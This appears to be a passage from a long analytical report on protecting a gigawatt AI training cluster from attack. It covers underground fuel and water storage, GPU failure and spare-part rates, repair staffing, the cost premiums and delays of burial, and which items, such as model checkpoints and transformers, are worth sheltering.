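Thirty days of fuel would fill Cheyenne Mountain's main chambers. That is a little over a million barrels, roughly the cargo of a large oil tanker. Several countries already store oil in larger rock caverns, so the storage is ordinary engineering. Refilling it during a siege would be harder, because replacing one day's fuel takes about 170 tanker truckloads.

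So much fuel next to the computing halls would also be a fire hazard. Cheyenne Mountain's original power plant burned down, according to U.S. Space Force's *Mountain, man legacies intertwined*. One of the complex's firefighters told Roughton that people in an ordinary building can leave when the alarm sounds, but those inside the mountain need his crew to tell them which way out is safe. The owner would want the fuel in separate caverns, downhill from the halls and behind its own fire doors.

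Water takes up eight times as much room as fuel. Storing a 30-day supply of both inside the mountain would add 1.6 million cubic meters of excavation to the compact layout's 2 million, and ten crews would need about nine more months to dig it. A 90-day supply would add more than two years of digging. Keeping the water in an open reservoir would be much cheaper. A 30-day supply would cover 14 hectares at a depth of ten meters, and it would be hard to destroy with bombs unless they breached a dam.

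These figures assume gas turbines that burn diesel and release nearly all their waste heat through the exhaust. Piston engines like those at Cheyenne Mountain would put roughly a quarter of the fuel's energy into their cooling water. If evaporative cooling towers had to remove that heat too, water use would rise by about 60%.

A site running on these stocks receives no deliveries, but it is not sealed, because its turbines and cooling towers need a constant flow of outside air. If every shaft were closed, the turbines would stop at once. Even with power from another source, a sealed cluster would need a closed reservoir of at least 690,000 cubic meters for each day of operation. Thirty days would require 21 million cubic meters, three times the volume of rock excavated from Krasnoyarsk-26.

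### How often a training cluster fails

Cheyenne Mountain's designers could stock fuel and food for a known number of people and engines. The owner of a 400,000-GPU training cluster also has to estimate how many GPUs will break. The earlier estimate of 190 interruptions a day was based on Meta's record of training Llama 3 in 2024. Some newer measurements give a higher figure, and others give a lower one.

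| Source of the rate | GPUs observed | Interruptions per day at the example cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 (2024) | 16,384 | 190 |
| Meta, recurring training job (2026) | about 32,000 | 115 |
| Meta, rate at larger scale (2026) | about 100,000 | 320 |
| Korean cluster (2025) | 504 | 245 |

Both 2026 rates come from Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*. On about 32,000 GPUs, they recorded 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, which is 40% below the Llama 3 rate if each server holds eight GPUs. At 100,000 GPUs, they report a failure every 18 minutes, which is nearly three times the per-GPU rate at 32,000, so failures may grow faster than the number of chips. Scaling any of these rates to 400,000 GPUs is therefore uncertain.

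The Korean figure comes from Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), which describes 17 failures in 55 days. The Korean cluster is the closest match to Abilene in hardware because its B200 chips are from the same generation, but 17 failures is a small sample, so the true rate could easily be 50% higher, or much lower.

Network links also fail, and estimates of how often differ even more. *MCCL* (2026) repeats a calculation that assumes each link lasts five years on average, which would give a 100,000-GPU cluster its first link failure in under half an hour. Alibaba measured a failure rate of only 0.057% per month for such links, as cited in *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). At that rate the example cluster, with one link per GPU, would lose about eight links a day, compared with about 220 under the five-year assumption. The measured rate is a better basis for ordering spares.

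### Restarts and replacements

Interruptions often don't damage any hardware. If a program crashes or a network connection drops briefly, engineers can restart training on the same chips. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites two figures for how common such cases are, 22.7% of failures in 19 large jobs at the Chinese company ByteDance and 73% of failures in a study of 256 GPUs.

Resetting a GPU or rebooting a server clears many of the remaining failures without a new part. Ten of Lablup's 17 failures had error codes for which Nvidia recommends a restart, a reset or a reboot. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) gives the clearest count of replacements. It reports 58 incidents in a year of running 128 older GPUs, of which only eight (13.8%) required new hardware: five processors, two network cards and one GPU. These were second-hand machines answering users' requests, so the failure rate may differ for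 new chips training at full load.

The Titan supercomputer, which ran from 2012 to 2019, provides a historical upper estimate of GPU failure rates. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, puts Titan's rate at about 0.3 per year. Many of Titan's original GPUs failed unusually early, and the replacements lasted longer.

| Assumption | Parts per day | 30 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
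| 115 interruptions a day, 14% needing a part | 16 | 480 | 1,400 |
| 6.25% of devices a year, as in *DumpsterCluster* | 68 | 2,100 | 6,200 |
| 320 interruptions a day, 77% needing a part | 250 | 7,400 | 22,000 |
| 0.3 failures per GPU a year, as at Titan | 330 | 9,900 | 30,000 |

The 77% in the third row comes from counting every ByteDance failure that a restart did not fix as a broken part, which is certainly too many. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites an IBM hardware failure rate of 2 to 5% a month, which falls between the extremes. If that rate is for servers with eight GPUs, the example cluster would have 33 to 83 failures a day, so a few thousand spare parts is a reasonable plan for a month.

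Spare trays would take up little space. If the owner stocked 6,200 complete trays of four GPUs each for 90 days, they would fill about 340 racks at 18 trays per rack. Those racks would occupy some 1,400 square meters, less than 1% of the compact layout. The main burden is buying about 25,000 GPUs that would sit idle until something broke. Technicians could greatly reduce the number of spare trays needed by repairing broken ones with smaller parts.

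Some of the spares should already be installed and connected. Salpekar and colleagues found that locating replacement GPUs after a failure could take up to five minutes, and that keeping a few on standby greatly shortened the search. Lablup's cluster kept three of its 63 servers in reserve, or about 5%. In the example cluster, 5% would be 20,000 GPUs. If each failure disabled a tray of four GPUs and nobody repaired anything, this reserve would last 74 days at 68 failures a day, or 20 days at 250. After that, training could continue on a slowly shrinking cluster.

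An owner can also remove weak machines before sealing the site. Three of the 63 servers in the Korean cluster accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a server from a job. At Meta, seven machines caused 37 interruptions from corrupted calculations. A few weeks of hard testing would find many such servers while the owner could still bring in replacements.

Interruptions may reduce the cluster's output more than the broken parts do. In conventional training, one failure stops every GPU until the job restarts, which took up to 10 minutes in Meta's tests at 100,000 GPUs. With a failure every 18 minutes, only 44% of the time is left for training. At the same rate per GPU, the example cluster would have a failure every four and a half minutes and never complete a 10-minute restart. Salpekar and colleagues avoid this by dividing the chips into groups that each hold a full copy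 of the model, so that the other groups keep training while one recovers. This raised the share of time spent training to 80%. A buried cluster would need such a method more than an ordinary one, because its chips would use stored fuel while they waited.

### Who would do the repairs

Teague and colleagues conclude that maintenance, not power or cooling, is the most severe obstacle to training a large model in a seabed data center. Technicians regularly have to unplug and reseat optical connectors, clean dust off fiber ends and swap failed links. Teague and colleagues think underground sites would be much easier to maintain, since people can walk to the racks.

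Microsoft's experimental underwater pod, Natick, seems to suggest that servers fail less often without people around. Less than 1% of its servers failed in two years, about an eighth of the rate on land, probably because dry nitrogen prevented corrosion and nobody bumped the cables. But the pod had no GPUs, and nitrogen does not prevent the optical failures that disrupt large clusters. Every technician would also need breathing equipment to work in a mountain hall filled with nitrogen.

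The cluster would need 30 to 80 repair technicians a day if each of its 115 to 320 daily interruptions took two hours of work and technicians worked eight-hour shifts. Other staff would run the turbines and pumps and provide security and fire service, so the total of 200 people assumed here is plausible. Cheyenne Mountain has 350 to 500 people at work on a normal day, but many of them run its warning systems rather than the building.

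A sealed cluster could be shorter of repair skills than of staff. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of about 2,000 AI chips where repair time depended mainly on the schedules of outside service companies. *ReviveMoE* notes that many of IBM's failures required the manufacturer's help. A sealed cluster would have to keep the manufacturer's engineers and their tools inside, or discard parts that a factory could have repaired.

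Power plants need specialists too. In 2022 a contractor won the job of overhauling two of Cheyenne Mountain's six generators, with work to run through 2023, according to Power Progress' *Cooper overhauling Space Force gen-sets* (2022). The example cluster would need 571 generators of that size, not counting spares.

### Running at lower power

Cheyenne Mountain can save power by turning off less important equipment while keeping its warning systems running. A training cluster can save little power without computing less, because the computing equipment uses 83% of the power and most of the rest is used to cool that equipment or supply it with power.

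If S is the fuel stock in cubic meters and p is the share of full power in use, the stock lasts:

T = S ÷ (6,000 × p) days

How much training the stock can support depends on how the owner reduces power. Switching off half the racks doubles the number of days but halves the work done in each. Slowing all the chips is better, because a slower chip can run at a lower voltage and use less energy per calculation. In the table, running the chips at 80% speed cuts the site's power to 60%, which is an illustrative assumption, not a measurement.

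| Operation | Power | 180,000 m³ of diesel lasts | Training done, in full-power days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full power | 1,000 MW | 30 days | 30 |
| All chips at 80% speed | 600 MW | 50 days | 40 |
| Half the racks off | 500 MW | 60 days | 30 |
| Nine-tenths of the racks off | 100 MW | 300 days | 30 |
| Training paused | 10 MW | about 8 years | 0 |

Cooling water would last longer by the same factor. The savings would be somewhat smaller in practice, because pumps and lighting use power even when the chips slow down, and diesel deteriorates long before eight years.

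A 30-day stock of diesel would cover a third of a 90-day training run at full power, or 44% of it if the chips ran slower. Completing the run on stored fuel at the lower speed would take 112 days and about 405,000 cubic meters of diesel, compared with 540,000 at full speed. An owner who expects a short siege might do better to pause training, since the site could wait for months on a small part of its fuel and then resume from the latest checkpoint.

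### The supply that runs out first

If an attacker closes every opening, trapped heat stops the cluster within minutes, or within a day if it has a closed reservoir and enough stored electricity to use it.

If air still reaches the turbines and cooling towers but the river supply and deliveries have stopped, cooling water is likely to run out before fuel. An owner who dug two caverns of 180,000 cubic meters each, one for diesel and one for water, would have enough fuel for 30 days but enough water for less than four. Doubling the water cavern would add about four days.

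With a working river connection, the limit would be diesel instead. If the site also had grid power, it would run out of spare GPUs first. Food would rarely be the limit, since one large truck could bring enough to feed 200 people for 90 days.

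## What hardening a gigawatt cluster would cost

About two-thirds of the budget for a gigawatt training cluster goes to chips, servers and network equipment, which cost the same underground as above ground. Burial raises only the cost of the remaining third, so it can make construction much more expensive and still add only about a tenth to the total. The owner may lose more money from the delay than it spends on excavation.

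### Where the money goes

The most useful 2026 estimate comes from *Financing the AI Buildout*, by the finance professor Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh (2026). He prices a 200 MW AI campus at $8.2 billion and a 1 GW campus at about $41 billion. His campus draws 1.2 times its IT load, as the example cluster does, so multiplying his 200 MW figures by five gives the cluster's budget.

He does not break the facility's cost down into building, power and cooling. Business Standard's *What does it cost to build an AI data centre in India?* cites Vinish Bawa of PwC India, who puts electrical systems at about 40% of a facility's cost and power and cooling together at 55 to 65%. The table applies those shares, using 60% for power and cooling combined.

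| Part of the example cluster | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and network | $28.0 billion | 68% |
| Electrical equipment | $4.4 billion | 11% |
| Cooling | $2.2 billion | 5% |
| Building, design and other work | $4.4 billion | 11% |
| Substations and grid connection | $2.0 billion | 5% |
| Total | $41.0 billion | 100% |

The building may cost less than this. ServerNews' *NF Group* reports that general construction accounts for 15% of the cost of a Russian facility. The same share here would be $1.7 billion.

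Other estimates of the total differ mainly in the price of chips. Exame's *Chips, refrigeração e energia* (2026) describes a Bloomberg scenario in which a gigawatt site near Abilene costs $30 billion, including $17.1 billion for chips and servers. Mujtaba's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports that the electronics manufacturer Foxconn puts a site with Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin racks at up to $47 billion. The site would hold 3,557 racks at $9.1 million each, or $32.4 billion.

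Subtracting the racks leaves $12.9 billion in Bloomberg's scenario and $14.6 billion in Foxconn's, close to Van Nieuwerburgh's $13 billion. The brokerage Bernstein attributes nearly a third of its $35 billion estimate, or almost $12 billion, to mechanical and electrical systems, not counting the building, as reported in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). The dollar cost of burial is therefore easier to estimate than its share of the budget, which falls as chips become more expensive.

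### The published premiums

Published estimates of what protection adds range from 10% to 400%, and most come from people talking about much smaller sites.

The lowest cost estimate is for surface measures such as nets, camouflage and jamming. Cybernews reports that Russia's recommendations could raise the price of data center services by about 10% on top of inflation. It also repeats a claim that a major outage can destroy 87% of a facility's value, but doesn't explain the calculation.

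iKS-Consulting expects building a data center underground to cost 30 to 40% more than building it on the surface, which is the usual premium in Russia. UA.NEWS's *Russia plans to bury data centers underground* attributes the extra cost to waterproofing, ventilation, fire suppression and evacuation systems. It also cites the consultancy's figure for surface data centers, 1.2 billion to 1.3 billion rubles per megawatt of IT load, or $15 million to $16 million at an assumed 80 rubles to the dollar. That is too little to include AI servers, which cost about $34 million per megawatt in the example cluster, so the premium probably applies to the facility alone.

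Kommersant's radio station also gives 40%, but its sources say most of this is operating cost. Foxconn puts the electricity bill for a gigawatt at $1.3 billion a year. If operating underground added 40% to the example cluster's bill, the owner would pay about $0.5 billion more each year. But Lefdal, which uses cold fjord water, needs less power for cooling and other overheads than the example cluster, so a site with a good supply of cold water need not pay this extra cost.

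In the radio station NSN's *Дата-центры уйдут под землю за несколько лет*, Ilya Massukh, who directs a Russian center for replacing imported technology, suggests estimating the cost of an underground data center by doubling the estimate for a well-equipped, protected surface site. He thinks using an existing mine would cost a little less because it needs less digging.

Eldar Murtazin of Mobile Research Group, however, told The Moscow Times, as relayed by Antena 3, that a data center in a former mine could cost two to five times as much as a conventional one. He attributes the extra cost to power and fiber-optic lines, groundwater pumps, and staff who have to travel to remote sites in shifts. Some of these costs come from the location rather than from being underground. Lefdal, a dry mine with a road and a grid connection, avoids most of the costs he lists.

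The governor of Kemerovo Region, by contrast, expects that putting data centers in former coal pits would save money on construction as well as cooling, according to Kommersant's *В Кузбассе предложили размещать дата-центры в бывших угольных карьерах*, though his region would benefit from the investment. The Kemerovo news site vse42.ru lists three risks: rising groundwater can weaken the foundations, leftover coal dust can catch fire by itself, and old workings can collapse. Dealing with these could cost more than constructing an ordinary building.

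The American estimate comes from Larry Hall, the owner of Survival Condo. He told Jones that a new hardened underground data center costs more than $2,000 per square foot, twice the surface price. Hall has an interest in making bunkers look affordable, and his price covers only the shelter, not power, cooling or servers. At $2,000 per square foot, Abilene's 4 million square feet would cost $8 billion underground, compared with $4 billion on the surface. The surface figure is close to the table's $4.4 billion for the building, so his prices are at least plausible.

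CNews' *В России спроектирован первый подземный ЦОД* (2026) reports that MeGa Plast, a construction company in Omsk, plans an underground data center with 4,200 AI racks beneath a 160-meter tower. The servers' 100 MW of waste heat would warm the tower's hotels and water park. The company estimates the total investment, including the tower, at 15.58 billion rubles. That figure is hard to believe, because at iKS-Consulting's rate an ordinary 100 MW surface data center would cost about eight times as much.

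### From a premium to a total

If s is the facility's share of the budget and m is the premium on the facility, burial raises the total by:

added share = s × m

The facility and its grid connection make up 32% of the example cluster's budget. If we round that share to 30%, a 35% premium on them adds 0.30 × 0.35 = 10.5% to the total.

| Premium on the facility | Based on | Added to the budget | Added cost |
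|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Surface measures in Russia | 3% | $1.2 billion |
| 35% | Russian estimate for underground sites | 10.5% | $4.3 billion |
| 100% | Massukh's rule, Murtazin's low figure | 30% | $12.3 billion |
| 400% | Murtazin's high figure | 120% | $49 billion |

The first row assumes that service prices and construction costs rise by the same percentage, which is only a rough guide. The table omits Hall's doubling because it applies only to the building. It would add about $4 billion, nearly the same as the 35% premium on the whole facility.

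Burial would become a smaller part of the budget if chips kept getting more expensive. CEOInterviews' *William Dally on AI infrastructure investment* (2026) quotes an Nvidia speaker as saying that a gigawatt site now costs $50 billion to $60 billion and will soon cost $80 billion to $100 billion. Nvidia sells the chips, so this is partly a sales forecast. If a site cost $90 billion, the $4.3 billion for burial would be less than 5% of the total.

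The formula leaves out spare chips. Fortune (2026) gives a price of $25,000 to $40,000 per GPU, so a 90-day stock of 25,000 spare GPUs would cost $0.6 billion to $1 billion, not counting the trays that hold them.

Hendrycks and colleagues warned of a cost of several hundred billion dollars, which looks far too high for one gigawatt. If the computing equipment costs $28 billion, the facility would have to cost about 21 times as much as it would on the surface for the total to reach $300 billion. Murtazin's highest estimate is five times the surface cost.

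### Checking the premiums against the price of rock

Excavation prices depend heavily on the rock and on local wages. The table assumes $200 per cubic meter for good rock that needs only bolts and sprayed concrete, and $1,000 for poor rock that needs a heavy lining in an expensive country. The entire budget of China's Project 816 was near the lower figure, at $200 to $270 per cubic meter of rock at the exchange rates of the time. Prices have risen a great deal since then, but that budget also paid for more than digging.

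| What the owner digs | Volume | At $200 per m³ | At $1,000 per m³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halls and tunnels, compact layout | 2.0 million m³ | $0.4 billion | $2.0 billion |
| Halls and tunnels, Abilene's floor area | 3.5 million m³ | $0.7 billion | $3.5 billion |
| Reservoir for one day's heat | 0.69 million m³ | $0.1 billion | $0.7 billion |
| Cavern for 30 days of diesel | 0.18 million m³ | under $0.1 billion | $0.2 billion |
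| Ducts for cooling with dry air | 5.5 million m³ | $1.1 billion | $5.5 billion |

Digging the space for a water-cooled cluster with Abilene's floor area would cost at most $3.5 billion, or 9% of the budget. The 35% premium would cover that and leave $0.8 billion for blast doors, protected water intakes and springs under the racks. In good rock, the premium would leave much more.

Digging alone would not double the cost. Hardening would add $12.3 billion only if the electrical and cooling equipment also cost far more underground, or if the owner chose a bad site. Cooling with dry air could add that much, because the ducts could cost more than the halls.

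### Scaling up from ten megawatts

The Russian forecast behind these estimates is for sites of 5 to 10 MW, and most of Survival Condo's clients want something smaller than a city block. Some costs would be a much smaller share of the total at a gigawatt site. A road tunnel 500 meters long with a cross-section of 100 square meters costs $25 million at $500 per cubic meter. If a 10 MW facility costs $130 million on the surface, the tunnel adds 19% to its cost. The example cluster would need perhaps four such tunnels, which would add less than 1% to the $13 billion cost of its facility.

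A larger site needs more air duct per megawatt if its halls are deeper. A 10 MW bunker just below ground might have air ducts 50 meters long. At the same air speed, a hall 500 meters inside a mountain needs ten times as much duct per megawatt. Water cooling avoids the ducts, but few places combine a large river or a coast with a gigawatt of power and enough sound rock for dozens of halls. A site that lacks one of these may need long transmission lines or pipelines that no estimate for a small bunker includes.

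Larger excavations also carry more geological risk. A single small hall can often avoid a fault that a row of 37 halls would cross. Bloomberg's scenario includes $2.79 billion for overruns on level ground in Texas. An underground project would need a larger reserve, at least until drilling had shown what the rock was like.

The 35% premium is therefore a reasonable central estimate for a good site with plenty of water, but the upper limit is uncertain, and a doubling would not be surprising at a poor site.

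### The price of delay

Digging the halls would take 13 to 22 months before the main installation work could begin. Hall expects an underground data center to take more than three years to build, compared with one and a half to three years on the surface. Massukh expects an underground one to take two to three years.

The schedule for surface clusters is not very reliable either. Quartz (2026) reports that xAI aimed to bring Colossus 2 to a gigawatt in 12 months, compared with 29 for Abilene. Abilene was originally due in March 2026. Palladium's *Wiring Capital to Compute* (2026) said in July that it might not have full power until mid-2027, though its last buildings were apparently running by November. A fair comparison between buried and surface clusters should count only the extra months that burial causes.

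The cost depends mostly on when the owner buys the chips. Epoch AI converts purchase prices into annual costs by multiplying them by 0.24 for servers and 0.13 for facilities. These factors cover both wear and the return investors expect on their money. For the example cluster:

Idle chips: $28 billion × 0.24 = $6.7 billion a year

Idle facility: $13 billion × 0.13 = $1.7 billion a year

If the chips arrived on the surface schedule and waited 22 months for their halls, the wait would cost the owner $12.3 billion, nearly three times the 35% construction premium. Foxconn's figures imply a similar loss, with depreciation of $7.8 billion a year for a full site. Chips with a five-year life would spend 37% of that life in storage. If they became obsolete after three years, each idle year would cost more. In Epoch AI's model of a gigawatt site, a three-year chip life raises the total annual cost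 from $8.5 billion to about $13 billion.

Nobody would plan to store $28 billion of chips for two years, but shorter waits already happen. Rzeczpospolita's *AI pożera Amerykę* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said the company owned AI chips it could not switch on because it lacked finished buildings. A fault in the rock could easily delay excavation and leave the owner of an underground data center in the same position.

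An owner who orders the chips only when the halls are nearly ready avoids most of that expense and gets newer chips. If the $4.3 billion premium is spent evenly over 22 months and capital costs 10% a year, interest adds only $0.4 billion. The owner still loses the profit the site would have made in the meantime.

*Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares two prices for that computing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says a gigawatt earns $40 billion a year, which matches the prices in contracts of three to six months. Contracts of five years or longer pay a quarter to just under half as much, or $10 billion to $20 billion a year. The example cluster's chips, facility and electricity cost about $9.7 billion a year. Under a long contract, a year's delay could therefore cost the owner between almost nothing and $10 billion in profit. Adding the cost of idle chips to the full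 lost revenue would count the chips twice, because the revenue has to pay for them.

Lost time in a race is harder to price. During a 22-month delay, a rival with a surface cluster could finish seven training runs of 90 days each. If the two sides were close at the start, the owner of the underground cluster might be so far behind when it opened that nobody would want to steal or destroy its model.

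The owner could avoid this by training on the surface during the digging, then installing the next generation of chips inside the mountain. The first cluster would stay exposed in the meantime, but the owner would lose no training time. This plan suits an owner who expects to buy a second cluster anyway.

### Other ways to spend the money

Air defense is an alternative to burying the cluster, which would cost $4.3 billion. A Patriot battery with its missiles costs roughly $1.1 billion, and each extra interceptor costs about $4 million. In the earlier example, 230 missiles arrive in repeated attacks of ten. Firing two interceptors at each missile would take 460 interceptors, at a cost of $1.8 billion. With the battery, the total is $2.9 billion, less than the cost of burial.

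Even if the defenders stopped 90% of the missiles, 23 would still get through, an average of one per attack. One hit on the cooling plant or substation might stop the cluster again. A company also cannot simply buy Patriot interceptors. But burying the cluster may not avoid the cost of air defense. Anton Averyanov of ST IT told Kommersant that an underground site would still need jamming, air defense and drone interceptors above it.

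Duplicate cooling is cheaper. The whole cooling plant costs about $2.2 billion in the example cluster's budget, or $1.66 billion by Bloomberg's figure. Adding ten spare towers to the original 33 would raise that cost by 30%, or roughly $0.5 billion to $0.7 billion. For an owner who mainly fears drones, spare towers and concrete around the transformers are probably the best first purchases.

A complete second cluster would cost another $41 billion, nearly ten times the 35% premium, but it would also double the owner's computing capacity in peacetime. An empty second facility, with power and cooling ready for chips moved from the first, would cost $13 billion, about what burial would add if it doubled the price of the facility. If burial cost that much, the owner might prefer the spare site, which an attacker would have to find and hit separately. But the spare site would help only if the chips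 survived the first attack, and moving them would take weeks.

### Who would pay

A large state could afford any of these sums. Even the $12.3 billion for a doubled facility is about the price of one American aircraft carrier. A government that considers a training cluster a strategic asset doesn't need the tunnels to be profitable, and it could use them for other purposes if AI hardware changed.

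Construction is cheaper in China than in the United States, but a cluster of Huawei chips would need a larger underground facility to match an American one. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* estimates construction at $6 million per megawatt in China and $10 million in the United States. It also estimates that Huawei's best AI system does nearly twice as many calculations as a current Nvidia rack but draws about four times the power. Matching a one-gigawatt American cluster with Huawei chips would therefore take about two gigawatts, and the facility would cost $12 billion instead of $10 billion. A 35% premium for hardening would add $4.2 billion in China and $3.5 billion in the United States. With Nvidia chips, China would keep its cost advantage.

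The large American technology companies could also afford hardening. Rzeczpospolita puts the planned 2026 spending of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta on AI infrastructure at about $745 billion, so $4.3 billion would be 0.6% of it. But their spending is already straining their finances. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the capital spending of five large companies will exceed their combined operating cash flow in 2026 for the first time. CNA's *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says* quotes his concern about the complicated borrowing that fills the gap. *Power without delivery*, from Moody's, warns lenders that a finished AI data center may earn nothing until it has power and passes its tests. Tunnels would delay that income further, and few other tenants would want them if the first one left.

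A company would also compare the premium with the risk it removes. Spread over the life of the facility using Epoch AI's factor of 0.13, the $4.3 billion premium comes to $0.56 billion a year. Burial is worth that expense if the chance of an attack exceeds 2% a year, assuming the attack would destroy all $28 billion of computing equipment and burial would certainly save it. If burial would save the equipment only half the time, the threshold is 4%. An owner in the Gulf might have judged the risk to be that high after March 2026. An owner in Texas would probably put it far lower, and would expect the government to deal with any enemy capable of bombing the state.

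Companies also change their plans faster than anyone can excavate an underground site. OpenAI and Oracle dropped an expansion of nearly a gigawatt at Abilene after OpenAI's cash-flow forecasts changed, according to Palladium. Because the site was above ground, they could leave land that another company could still use. If they had already started excavating a mountain, they would have had to keep paying for the work or lose the large sum they had already spent on it.

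## Protecting only the model weights, spares and core equipment

An owner who decides against burying a whole cluster can still shelter the items that would take longest to replace. Most of them are small and produce no heat in storage, so they can be kept in a sealed vault, whereas a running cluster would overheat and stop within minutes if it were sealed in.

### How large a checkpoint is

Developers usually store each weight of a finished model as a 16-bit number, which takes two bytes, so a trillion weights take 2 terabytes (TB). Resuming an interrupted training run takes more. The optimizer, the procedure that decides how far to adjust each weight, usually keeps two running averages per weight. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TierCheck*, count 12 bytes for these averages and a more precise copy of the weight, plus two for the 16-bit version:

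S = 10¹² × 14 bytes = 14 TB

Real checkpoints come close to this. *BitSnap* (2025) gives 2.3 TB for GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, or about 13 bytes per weight. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes checkpoints that need only 12. A checkpoint can omit the 16-bit weights because software can recreate them from the more precise ones. One that also includes the latest calculated adjustments might need 16 bytes per weight.

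Saving only the 2 TB of weights would be a mistake. *LLMTailor* (2026) warns that training can resume with large spikes or noisy updates if the optimizer's averages are missing, and *DataStates-LLM* (2026) calls these averages essential for a successful restart.

The vault can still be very small. Thirty full checkpoints and the 60 TB of training data assumed earlier total 480 TB, which would fit on 16 hard drives of 30 TB each. Two sets of these drives would fit in one cabinet.

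### Keeping the vault up to date

Training software often keeps recent checkpoints in the memory of the server that produced them or a neighboring one, because it can reload them quickly. Han and colleagues point out that a power or cooling failure across a whole rack erases both copies, leaving only the one in remote storage. They tested their system on 16 GPUs and were addressing ordinary breakdowns, so their remote storage could be in another room. An owner who expects bombs needs a copy well outside the blast. Amazon customers in the Gulf lost data because they had no copy elsewhere.

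The link speed R, in bits per second, depends on the size of the checkpoint S in bytes and the time T between copies in seconds:

R = 8 × S ÷ T

The table applies this to a 14 TB checkpoint. The last column uses the example cluster's total cost of about $9.7 billion a year, or $1.1 million an hour. The 2.2-hour interval comes from the Korean cluster that Lablup studied, where each failure set work back by 0.98 hours on average.

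| New copy every | Link speed | Training lost, at worst | Cost of that training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour | 31 Gbit/s | 2 hours | $2 million |
| 2.2 hours | 14 Gbit/s | 4.4 hours | $5 million |
| Day | 1.3 Gbit/s | 2 days | $53 million |
| Week | 0.2 Gbit/s | 2 weeks | $370 million |

At this link speed, sending one copy takes the whole interval between copies, so the worst loss is two intervals of training. If an attack comes just before a copy arrives, the newest complete copy in the vault is two intervals old.

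A private fiber line can easily carry hourly copies. Each server in the Korean cluster has eight 400 Gbit/s network ports, and a single port could send 14 TB in under five minutes. The cluster's storage wrote checkpoints at about 40 GB/s, so writing 14 TB would take about six minutes.

Compression would help on a slower link. *BitSnap* reports shrinking the 16-bit weights by a factor of 16 and halving the optimizer's data, which would reduce 14 TB to about 6 TB. Part of the saving comes from storing numbers less precisely, so the owner should test that training resumes properly from a compressed copy.

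The vault should also hold several older checkpoints, because a saboteur or a software fault could corrupt the newest one and operators might not notice for days.

### The other candidates

Code takes up little space, and engineers usually have copies of it elsewhere. Training data is bulkier but partly replaceable. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) notes that developers often scrape it from public sources or buy it. Cleaning and filtering it again could still take months, so a second copy on a few drives is worth having.

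Keeping a useful number of spare chips is expensive. A reserve of 40,000 GPUs, a tenth of the example cluster, would cost about $2.8 billion, almost two-thirds of the $4.3 billion that burying the whole site might add. eTeknix's *New NVIDIA B300 Chip Orders Face Up to 40-Week Delays* cites supply-chain sources who say new orders take 26 to 40 weeks for Nvidia's B300 and 14 to 26 weeks for the GB300, which combines a GPU with a conventional processor. Those waits are for ordinary orders, and a buyer who needed 400,000 chips would probably wait longer.

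Core switches connect the different parts of the cluster's network. In a standard three-layer network, the number of core switches is the number of GPUs divided by the number of ports on each switch:

400,000 ÷ 128 ≈ 3,100

The switches would fill about 160 racks at 20 per rack. A reserve one-tenth that size would be manageable, but switches are useful only if enough chips survive for them to connect.

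The control systems, which run the pumps, valves and circuit breakers, take up a few cabinets. Their hardware is fairly standard, but engineers adjust the settings to each plant over months of testing, so a saved copy of the settings may be worth more than the spare hardware.

Large transformers take the longest to replace. The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines* reports an average US wait of about 128 weeks, and three to five years for the biggest units. pv magazine (2026) cites PwC analysts who put the longest waits at four years. A cluster with its own power plant also needs step-up transformers, which raise the generators' voltage. The wait for these passed 160 weeks in early 2026, according to ColoradoBiz, up from 144 weeks in a spring 2025 survey reported by Power Magazine. High-voltage circuit breakers had a wait of 125 weeks in late 2025.

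The table sets these items side by side. The times for switches and control systems are assumptions.

| Item | Bulk | Replacement time | What its survival restores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | 14 TB each | The whole run, up to 90 days, once a cluster is available | Training progress |
| Code and data | About 60 TB | Months without a copy | The ability to start or resume a run |
| Spare chips, 10% | About 560 racks | 14 to 40 weeks or more | A tenth of the computing power |
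| Core switches, 10% | About 16 racks | 26 weeks | Links between surviving chips |
| Control systems | A few cabinets | 10 to 30 weeks | Safe operation of power and cooling |
| Two spare transformers | Two chambers of 3,600 m³ | About 128 weeks | Half of the grid supply |
| High-voltage breakers | A small hall | 125 weeks | The connection to the grid |

### The slowest replacement

An owner can order all the replacements at once, so the recovery takes roughly as long as the slowest one:

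T = max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ)

Sheltering an item shortens the recovery only if its replacement would otherwise be ready last. The next table assumes that an attack wrecks the substations, computing halls and chips, that crews need 52 weeks to rebuild the halls and cooling plant, and that new chips arrive in 40 weeks.

| What the owner sheltered | Slowest replacement | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Transformers | 128 weeks |
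| A full set of chips | Transformers | 128 weeks |
| All transformers | Breakers | 125 weeks |
| All transformers and breakers | Halls and cooling | 52 weeks |
| Transformers, breakers and chips | Halls and cooling | 52 weeks |

A full set of spare chips would cost more than $20 billion and save no time in this example, because the chips would have no building or power. Sheltering the transformers alone would save three weeks, and sheltering the breakers as well would save another 73 weeks.

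Spare transformers and breakers are most valuable after an attack on the substations alone. The chips and halls would then be intact but idle, at a cost of about $8.4 billion a year by Epoch AI's factors, or $21 billion over 128 weeks. With spares on hand, crews might restore power within weeks, though moving and testing a transformer of about 200 tonnes is slow. The spares also have to match the site's voltages.

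The actual saving would probably be smaller. Published waiting times are for a new customer at the back of the queue, and a government could give the owner a transformer meant for somebody else. The owner could also bring in trailer-mounted turbines, as xAI did at Southaven, if any were for sale. The Next Web reports that one manufacturer, GE Vernova, has a gas-turbine backlog of 100 GW.

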